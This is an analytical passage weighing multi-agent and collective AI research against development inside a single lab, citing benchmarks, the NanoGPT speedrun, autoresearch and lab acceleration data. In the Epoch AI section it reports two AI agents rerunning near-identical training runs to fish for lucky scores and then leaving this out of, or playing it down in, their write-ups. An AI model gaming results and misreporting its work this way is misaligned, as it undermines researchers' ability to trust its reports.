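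Routing brings a further cost. Liao and colleagues calculate that a neural router's error rate grows in proportion to √(K/n), where n is the number of examples used to train it. They conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, because too few bring little specialisation and too many are hard to choose between. But their formula for the total error is

error ≤ KC / N^(1/d) + routing cost

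and both terms rise with K, so it actually favours a single agent. An ideal number above one would require d to fall as people divide the tasks more finely. That is plausible, but the formula leaves it out. The paper also finds that the advantage shrinks as tasks share more structure, and most work with language shares grammar, facts and ways of reasoning.

Liao and colleagues have a stronger argument about agents that work in a chain. The chain succeeds only if every agent does, so the agents' probabilities of success multiply. Liao and colleagues recommend adding checks where errors have had time to build up. They blame the failures of existing groups of agents on poor arrangement. This may often be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any group that performs worse than a single model can be called badly arranged.

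### What handovers cost

An invented job with 20 steps shows how much the connections matter. One generalist succeeds at 95 per cent of steps. Specialists succeed at 99 per cent, but after every step they must pass the work on, and sometimes the next agent misreads a figure or never receives a detail it needs. If each step succeeds with probability s and each handover with probability h, and any failure ruins the job, then

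P(job succeeds) = (s × h)²⁰

| | Each step | Each handover | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 95% | None needed | 36% |
| Specialists, good handovers | 99% | 97% | 44% |
| Specialists, weaker handovers | 99% | 95% | 29% |

The specialists fail at 1 per cent of steps and the generalist at 5 per cent, so the specialists do better overall only if more than about 96 per cent of handovers succeed (0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96).

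Better organisation can make a large difference. If each specialist does five steps in a row, the job needs only four handovers, and the specialists finish it 67 per cent of the time even with the less reliable handovers. If they hand over after every step but notice each failed handover and retry it once, they finish 78 per cent of the time. An open network of strangers' systems is at a disadvantage with both methods, since its members may be too narrow to do several steps in a row and may not know what a correct handover from an unfamiliar agent looks like.

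### Controlled comparisons

Supporters expect teams of agents to benefit from specialising, working in parallel and checking each other's work, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that worked independently, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The single agent could take more turns, so it had the same total budget as the groups.

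| Tasks | One agent's score | Best change for a group | Worst change for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best groups reached 63.1 per cent in financial research. The average effect across all the tasks was −0.3 per cent.

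The structure of the tasks explains the extreme results. In financial research, separate agents could study news, company filings and the business's operations at the same time, whereas a lone agent worked through them in turn and covered less. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The group then used much of its budget on messages.

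The financial result closely resembles Tomašev and colleagues' example and is the best evidence for their division of labour. However, each group consisted of copies of one model, so the gain came from dividing the research, and a single lab could obtain it without outside contributors.

Other studies compare groups with the cheapest way to use extra computation, which is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design groups of agents automatically. Taking the most common of five answers from one model generally did better, often at under a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the stronger models. In the automatic designs, the researchers found agents with different titles doing the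 same work. They then created a financial puzzle with parts that agents could solve separately, and designed a group for it by hand. One agent worked out the structure of the problem, others looked up prices and did the calculations, and ordinary code directed the work and compared the results. This group beat the automatically designed ones at a lower cost.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. Single agents matched or beat the groups. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the information it is given.

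Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies, including the three just described. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67 per cent of the time on average, a debate between five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote among the five agents' opening answers 74.7 per cent, so the discussion made the result worse than the vote alone. Across the studies, groups scored on average 4.2 points below single models that could answer several times or had a matched budget. The gap was only 1.2 points where the studies controlled a particular resource, such as thinking tokens. Six of the nine studies were designed to examine groups sceptically, so these averages probably understate what well-designed groups can do.

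*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reported the clearest positive result. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated sampling at comparable compute, and a mixture of agents, in which some models combine the answers of others, scored 2.7 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran both methods on the same test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and found no gain from debate and a loss of 7.2 points from the mixture. Results on such questions seem to depend heavily on the model and the setup.

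According to *PACE*, communication can help if agents hold different information, if something outside the group can check their work, or if their models make different mistakes. *WybeCoder* (2026) provides encouraging evidence for outside checks. Its agents write programs and proofs that the programs are correct. A group that split the work into subgoals kept benefiting from a larger budget up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, starting a fresh attempt became the better use of the budget after about 22 calls.

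Differences in information and in mistakes are closer to what separately built systems would offer, but tests of them have had poor results so far. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two private facts that favoured the right one. A single copy given all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. When the five copies discussed the choice, they were right 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and every copy mentioned all its private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. In another test, he combined Llama with Qwen, a model from a different company. Their mistakes overlapped less, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. More capable models may well share information better.

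### Do stronger single models weaken the hypothesis?

Tomašev and colleagues argued that models' abilities are patchy, noting that most models could not complete software tasks of three hours or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a three-hour task 93 per cent of the time.

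This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because groups add less as single agents improve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A simple model in *PACE* suggests one reason. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If p is the share of agents that are right, then

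change in p = (1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that threshold is 75 per cent. A group that starts at 50 per cent rises to 60 after one round, and a group that starts at 85 falls to 81. Better models may also be harder to talk out of a right answer, which would lower b and raise the threshold.

Handovers must also become more reliable as the systems improve. Suppose the generalist in the 20-step job improves from 95 to 99 per cent reliability at each step, and the specialists from 99 to 99.8. The specialists still fail at a fifth as many steps as the generalist, but to outperform it they now need more than 99 per cent of handovers to succeed, up from 96.

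Experience with real models is similar. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 alone reliably beat elaborate groups built from its predecessor, GPT-4o, while using less than half the tokens. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning work, found that specialised software written around a model can become a hindrance when a better model arrives. It still recommends coordinating agents from different providers, but with each agent being a complete system that its provider has tuned to its own model.

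METR's figures come largely from software tasks, so a model with a long horizon may still have gaps elsewhere that specialists could fill. Better training could close those gaps, but it cannot give a model permission to read a hospital's records or operate a factory's machines. In the test with four candidates, one model with all the evidence did far better than five with parts of it, so owners willing to share will usually do better to give everything to one strong system. Separate systems are most useful where owners refuse, as in Falcon's scheme. The outside contributors would then supply information and permissions, and most of the general ability would come from whichever lab built the orchestrator.

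## The case for research shared among many developers and their AI agents

Owners who refuse to share their records can still share what they learn about training. A new method is often a few lines of code, which other people can test on their own computers. Supporters of shared research argue that many independent experimenters can find better methods than one lab, because an improvement takes much more work to find than to check.

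The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave them a good example in March 2026, when his agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code and found about 20 that helped, or one in 35. At five minutes a try, each improvement took about three hours to find, but anyone could repeat the successful run in five minutes. If each try succeeds with probability p, then for n independent tries

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

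If each try has a 1 in 35 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent for 35 tries and 94 per cent for 100. The argument depends on the experimenters trying different things and on cheap tests predicting the results of expensive runs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

People were sharing research this way before agents joined in. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, people compete to train a language model with 124 million weights to a validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Every record comes with its code, so the next contestant can build on it. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

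By one count, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest a further 1.6 times. The community therefore contributed mainly by finding other people's ideas and making them work together.

Its most influential invention is Muon, an optimizer from the third record. The accumulated gradient M for a block of weights usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong:

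M = UΣVᵀ → update ≈ UVᵀ

Here Σ holds the strength of each direction. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales M down and repeatedly applies a formula that needs only multiplication and addition. In one version, each round changes a strength s to

2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 1.00 after two, while a strength of 0.1 takes five rounds to reach 1.00. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later trained those models with Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the contest's model.

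### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, automated this kind of work with a 630-line program called autoresearch. A person writes the instructions, and an AI agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the training code and the results so far.
2. Edit the code, for example by changing the learning rate or the number of layers.
3. Train a small model for five minutes.
4. Measure its validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions.
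5. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise restore the old code.

The rules forbid the agent from editing the file that prepares the data and measures the loss, so it cannot improve its score by making the test easier.

In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. The 700-experiment run took two days. The 20 changes from that run also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

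Critics replied that companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that older systems were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). He also said that the changes were real but not novel or ground-breaking research (*An apple picking model for AI R&D*). Many were adjustments to numerical settings.

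A single human decision had recently sped up *nanochat*, the project that Karpathy's agent was improving, more than the agent's 20 changes did. The project's leaderboard credits Karpathy and a contributor called ddudek with switching to a dataset from Nvidia, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27 per cent. The agent's changes cut it by 11 per cent.

Karpathy wanted the next version to have many agents exploring different paths at once. Kahn quotes him as saying that the goal is "to emulate a research community" of PhD students rather than a single one. Agents would collaborate on small models and test the most promising ideas on larger ones, and people could help if they wished.

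### Networks of agents

Volunteers started building such communities within days. In the *Show HN* launch post for autoresearch@home, austinbaggio (2026) compared the project to SETI@home. Each participant's agent reads the best result so far, tries a change on the participant's own GPU and publishes the result. When an agent beats the record, its code becomes the starting point for all the others. The company Ensue runs a shared memory that also stores failed attempts.

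The network reached 81 agents and 2,300 experiments, according to BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. It also had more than 1,000 untested proposals about how to choose and order training data. These totals don't measure how much the agents gained by sharing. Measuring that would require counting accepted gains and repeated experiments, and comparing the network with agents that worked alone on the same budget.

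A second network, Hyperspace, ran 333 experiments with 35 agents on the night of 8 March. VentureBeat reports that one agent reduced its model's loss by 21 per cent with Kaiming initialisation, a standard rule for choosing starting weights, and that 23 others adopted it within hours. Agents on laptops, which could run fewer experiments, concentrated on starting weights and normalisation, while those on powerful GPUs tried aggressive learning rates. Different hardware may therefore lead agents to explore different ideas.

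Hyperspace's founder was also impressed that the agents rediscovered in 17 hours techniques that human researchers had taken years to develop. This is weak evidence of research ability, because the language models behind the agents had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of those techniques. A 21 per cent gain from a standard rule also suggests that the starting code was poor.

Without coordination, many agents would repeat each other's work. If 1,000 agents each chose at random from 1,000 ideas, they would try only about 632 different ones. Real agents probably overlap more, since many run on the same few models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes five runs in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. In four of them, Anthropic's model Fable found the same trick of training on small images first and enlarging them later. Fable usefully carried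 over an idea common in other contests and missing from this one, but three of the four runs added nothing to the discovery.

A shared memory reduces this waste, though recorded failures can mislead. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study of agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, found that a negative result applies only to the exact code where the agent tested the change. One agent set a record by returning to a setting that had failed earlier. Another found pairs of changes that improved training when combined, though each change made it worse on its own. A community that keeps only changes with immediate gains would miss such pairs, so it may do better if some members work from code that is not currently the best.

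### Building models like open-source software

Speedrunners share a recipe, and everyone who uses it has to train a new model from scratch. In a 2021 essay, the computer scientist Colin Raffel made the more ambitious proposal that people keep improving one trained model, the way programmers improve open-source software. A contributor would send a patch that changes a small part of the weights. Maintainers would test it automatically, merge it with other patches and release numbered versions. Contributors could then build on the original training without paying for it again.

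His group later developed Git-Theta, which extends Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to track and merge changes to a model's weights. Merging can work well for models fine-tuned from the same strong base, but no leading model has been built through a steady stream of patches from outsiders. Developers usually release a finished model and later replace it, and patches for the old weights may not work with the new ones. Patches to a model are also harder to test than patches to software, because a small change to the weights can alter answers on unrelated subjects.

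### Do gains on small models transfer to large ones?

Karpathy's results are good evidence that gains on a small model transfer to a somewhat larger one. His agent tuned a 12-layer model, and the changes also improved one about twice as deep. The gains are unlikely to be specific to the text on which he measured loss, since the GPT-2 comparison uses a separate set of tests. Every change to *nanochat* must also work for models of any depth.

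But a *nanochat* run of this kind takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Covenant-72B took about 12,000 times as much. Muon has kept working across an increase in compute that large, but few other ideas from the speedrun are known to have done so. Prime Intellect, which has invested heavily in these contests, is not convinced that the methods they produce will scale.

Karpathy's plan to test promising ideas on larger and larger models is sensible, but checking an idea becomes more expensive at each stage. Small contributors can run the first tests, but the last ones require a large cluster. The big labs are well placed to run these, and they can take any published idea, combine it with what their own agents find and keep the result secret. Shared research may therefore speed up everyone's progress without helping collective projects catch up.

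### Does a shared score get overfitted?

When thousands of agents try to lower the same score, some will succeed through luck. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set by favouring changes that suit that text. Randomness in training causes a similar problem. A random seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and other chance choices, and a better seed lowers the measured loss without improving the method. The changes that autoresearch kept included new seeds.

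Prime Intellect guarded against this by requiring eight runs on fixed seeds for every record. Their average loss had to be below 3.27859, instead of 3.28, which gave a useless change about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. If single runs have standard deviation σ, then by the usual bell-curve calculation

3.09 × σ / √8 ≈ 0.0014, so σ ≈ 0.0013

Even with this rule, two or three of 2,300 useless changes would be expected to pass. A network that accepted any lower loss from a single run would let through far more, and each lucky result would become everyone's new baseline. Repeating the winners on new seeds and new text would catch most of these errors. Eight runs still take much less compute than 35 failed attempts followed by a success, so the basic argument still holds, at least for small models.

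### Can agents do open-ended research?

Agents have quickly become good at improving a fixed score. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known NanoGPT speedrun records, even with detailed hints. In May 2026, two agents beat the human record in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

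People contributed a great deal to that result. The team intervened about 100 times, and the agents needed new human records to keep improving. The agents failed to improve on the baseline when the team told them to use only novel ideas. They also rejected some promising methods too early because they had not adjusted the learning rate for those methods.

In the August study, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access and compared 18 models over 153 runs. By then, people had reduced the record from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which was 82 per cent of that reduction. Nearly all the models produced similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best ones stood out mainly because they tested borderline results more carefully.

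Epoch AI set a harder task in October. It gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for training a model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their techniques with a recent human invention, unknown to both, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

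Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand. A volunteer community would have to do the same for every submission, as well as checking training updates from strangers.

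Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the fixed score. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken GPU environments. The original authors graded the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

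The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

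Reviewing seemed easier for the agents than research. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing programs never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This may mean that open-ended research also takes less work to check than to do, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

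Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. Newer models are also better. In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on work that is harder to score. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on Epoch AI's task, though it still failed to match the human method, which it had probably seen in its training data.

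Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much progress at the leading labs depends on open-ended research and how much on steady improvement of known scores. In the NanoGPT speedrun, borrowed and adapted ideas produced about a 20-fold gain, while new inventions produced less than a twofold gain. If large models improve in a similar way, networks of agents could contribute a lot without inventing anything, as long as people keep publishing ideas for them to test.

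## The case for development inside a single lab

Supporters of single-lab development argue that a large model is one tightly connected product, and that an organisation that controls every part of it can improve it faster than contributors who must first agree with each other. They also count the labs' secrecy as an advantage. Speedrunners and their agents need a steady supply of published ideas, and the leading labs keep many of their best ones secret.

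### Coase and the cost of contracts

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) argues that buying something on a market costs more than its price, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms and write a contract that covers whatever may go wrong. An employer avoids much of this by making one general contract with each worker and then giving instructions as the need becomes clear. Management has costs too, since managers make more mistakes as a firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it on the market.

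A lab can easily buy some of the work of building a model, such as 10,000 worked mathematics problems, which it can order from a contractor and check by sampling on delivery. A contract for directing a pretraining run would be much harder to write, because nobody knows beforehand which mixture of data will work, when progress will stall or what the team should change when it does. Coase's theory therefore predicts that labs will buy examples and rent processors but keep the design and direction of training in-house, which is roughly what they do. Benkler's volunteers need no contracts, but pretraining lacks the small modules and easy integration that he considers necessary for their success.

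### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of people who are already busy, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. If each of n people must coordinate with every other, the number of links is n(n−1)/2:

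- 10 people: 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links
- 300 people: 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 links

A team of 300 has thirty times as many people as a team of 10, but almost a thousand times as many links between pairs of members. If each link took five minutes a week, a member of the small team would spend 45 minutes a week on coordination, and a member of the large team about 25 hours.

The formula applies to both companies and volunteers, and both can reduce the number of links by dividing people into teams. If thirty teams of ten coordinate only through their leaders, there are 30 × 45 links within the teams and 435 between the leaders, for a total of 1,785. BigScience had a similar structure, with about 300 traced contributors in 30 working groups.

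Teams save this much communication only if they can work fairly independently, which BigScience's groups could not always do under their deadline. A company with the same problem can merge two teams or have a manager settle a dispute, but volunteers can ignore both decisions. Brooks's law is therefore a weak argument against large collective projects in general, but a much better one against collective work on tasks that are hard to separate.

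### Changing several parts together

Developers can seldom judge one part of a model's design without the rest. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes three layers of a modern system. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. A change in one layer can alter what works best in another.

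An invented example shows how this can mislead people who control only one part. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Old data mixture | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| New data mixture | 2.52 | 2.42 |

Some changes to a model's data and architecture lower the loss only when made together. Suppose a new data mixture alone raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.52, a new architecture alone also raises it, and the two together lower it to 2.42. If separate groups test the changes, each will drop its own, and only someone who can change both will find the improvement. Prime Intellect's agents found real pairs of changes like this in the NanoGPT speedrun, so a public project can find them too when every contributor can edit the whole recipe. This is much harder in federated training, where no one sees all the data.

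A single lab can also move its people and computers from one stage of training to another when progress slows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### Failed runs and private knowledge

When the loss suddenly rises during a run on a single cluster, engineers can stop the run, return to saved weights and replay the same data on the same machines, changing one thing at a time until they find the cause. In an open run, the machine that sent the bad update may have left. The organisers can still respond without knowing the cause, as Covenant AI did when it cut the outer step size after progress stalled.

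Failures also teach a lab what to avoid. Papers seldom report them, so a lab that keeps its staff and records may know a great deal that its rivals must find out for themselves. Outsiders cannot measure this knowledge directly, but the labs' behaviour suggests it is valuable. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

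### Revenue and users

Revenue from a successful model helps pay for its successor. Benjamin Todd calls this a flywheel. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026, up to the time he wrote, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. BLOOM, in contrast, was paid for by a grant, and its makers gave it away, so it brought in no money for another model.

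Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which own most of the data centres, made capital investments of about $410 billion in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) forecast a 77 per cent increase for 2026. These totals include much besides training, and some of the money pays for computers that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Investors will commit such sums only if they expect a return, and a project that gives its model away has to offer people another reason to pay.

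Users also give labs feedback every day. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic trained on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out. Anthropic announced its policy in August of that year and said it would keep these conversations for up to five years. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. The labs' own staff also provide feedback. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses feedback from the company's internal use of AI as one reason progress has felt sudden.

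The value of this data is easy to overstate. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, user feedback accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The default exemption for businesses also excludes many of the working records that Project Tapestry hopes to use. Cursor's advantage seems more secure, because it can change its product, record what programmers do and release a retrained model within hours. A community that receives only copies of old conversations cannot run such experiments.

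### Pretraining speeds up at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published rare evidence of what a lab can do with these advantages. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave figures for how well the company's models predicted text they had not seen. He used log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss:

L = −(1/T) · [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

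A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4 scores −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 for it, and L is the average over all T tokens. Raising e to the power L gives the ordinary perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
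| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The blog of Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team cared about these small differences. To predict new text slightly better, a model must have learned more of the structure behind it, and a small reduction in loss can bring a disproportionately large change in what the model can do.

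*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown.

This result calls for caution, partly because the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so some of the improvement could reflect more code in the training data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also notes that the sample of held-out text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact.

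The cause is also in dispute. The new trend could be read as the start of the avalanche of pretraining advances that Pachocki expects AI could help bring as soon as 2027. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation that fits the dates well: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and then used computing capacity it had not been able to exploit before.

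If gw is right, the episode is evidence both for and against single-lab development. OpenAI got through two years of disappointing pretraining because reinforcement learning kept improving its products, and it still had the staff and computers to benefit when the fix came. No volunteer project has survived a comparable failure. But integration did not prevent the failure, and secrecy kept outsiders who might have spotted the problem from seeing it.

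### Labs that use their own unreleased models

A lab can use a new model before anyone else has access to it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

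Use of these agents grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of computing a day for agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October, at customer prices. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise both success rates without any improvement in the agents.

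OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. Smaller teams might appeal partly because fewer people have to coordinate with each other. By Brooks's formula, reducing a group from 300 people to 180 cuts the possible links between them from 44,850 to 16,110, although people also have to instruct the agents and check their work.

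METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether agents speed up the research as a whole. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

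Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump, but that the later internal models make this much less plausible. Outside contributors therefore learn late how fast a lab is moving and what tools it is using.

The Rundown AI suggests that the advantage could compound, if each model helps to build the next. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose exclusive use of a new model makes a lab 1.9 times as fast for three months. Compared with a rival at the ordinary pace, the lab gains

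(1.9 − 1) × 3 months = 2.7 months of progress

and it could gain a similar lead from each later model. The true figure is probably smaller, because rivals have recent models of their own, and the lab's agents may help most with the easiest parts of the work.

Critics doubt that the agents are helping as much as the headline figures imply. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, which may be the same improvement arriving later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks put the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time at 33 times what OpenAI measured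 in its own work and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, although they said agents had contributed key insights to the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The labs clearly benefit from early access, and on present evidence the benefit is larger than what outside networks of agents have shown. It is still uncertain how much of the recent speed early access explains.

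### The replies from the collective side

Supporters of collective development answer that no lab works alone. Labs train on text the public wrote, pay contractors for examples, run open-source software and build on published research. This is true, but it is mainly an argument about fairness. It gives writers and programmers a claim to credit or payment without showing that they could build a better model themselves. Coase would expect a successful firm to use freely available inputs from outside and do the expensive coordination itself.

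The reply weakens the claim that private knowledge is decisive. Most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from borrowed and adapted ideas. If frontier training is at all similar, a lab's secrets are a fairly small addition to a large body of public knowledge. That body would grow more slowly if every lab stopped adding to it.

A more direct reply is that several companies are competing, not one lab working alone. They share less with each other than volunteers do, so the coordination that Coase's firm achieves internally doesn't extend between them. Suppose it takes 35 experiments to find an improvement and one to check it, as in Karpathy's early runs. Four labs that kept their results secret would need 4 × 35 = 140 experiments for all of them to have the improvement. If the first to find it published the result, the other three would only have to check it, for a total of 35 + 3 = 38.

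nostalgebraist's account of the two doublings, if it is correct, may be a real example of this waste. Anthropic reached in late 2025 a rate of improvement that OpenAI had reached about a year earlier. Other things could explain the delay, such as different priorities or less compute, and separate efforts sometimes find different solutions. Defenders of the labs can also argue that a company pays for the 35 experiments because it expects to keep the result. Duplication is still a genuine cost of single-lab development, and this reply bears on how fast the whole field advances as well as on who gets the credit.

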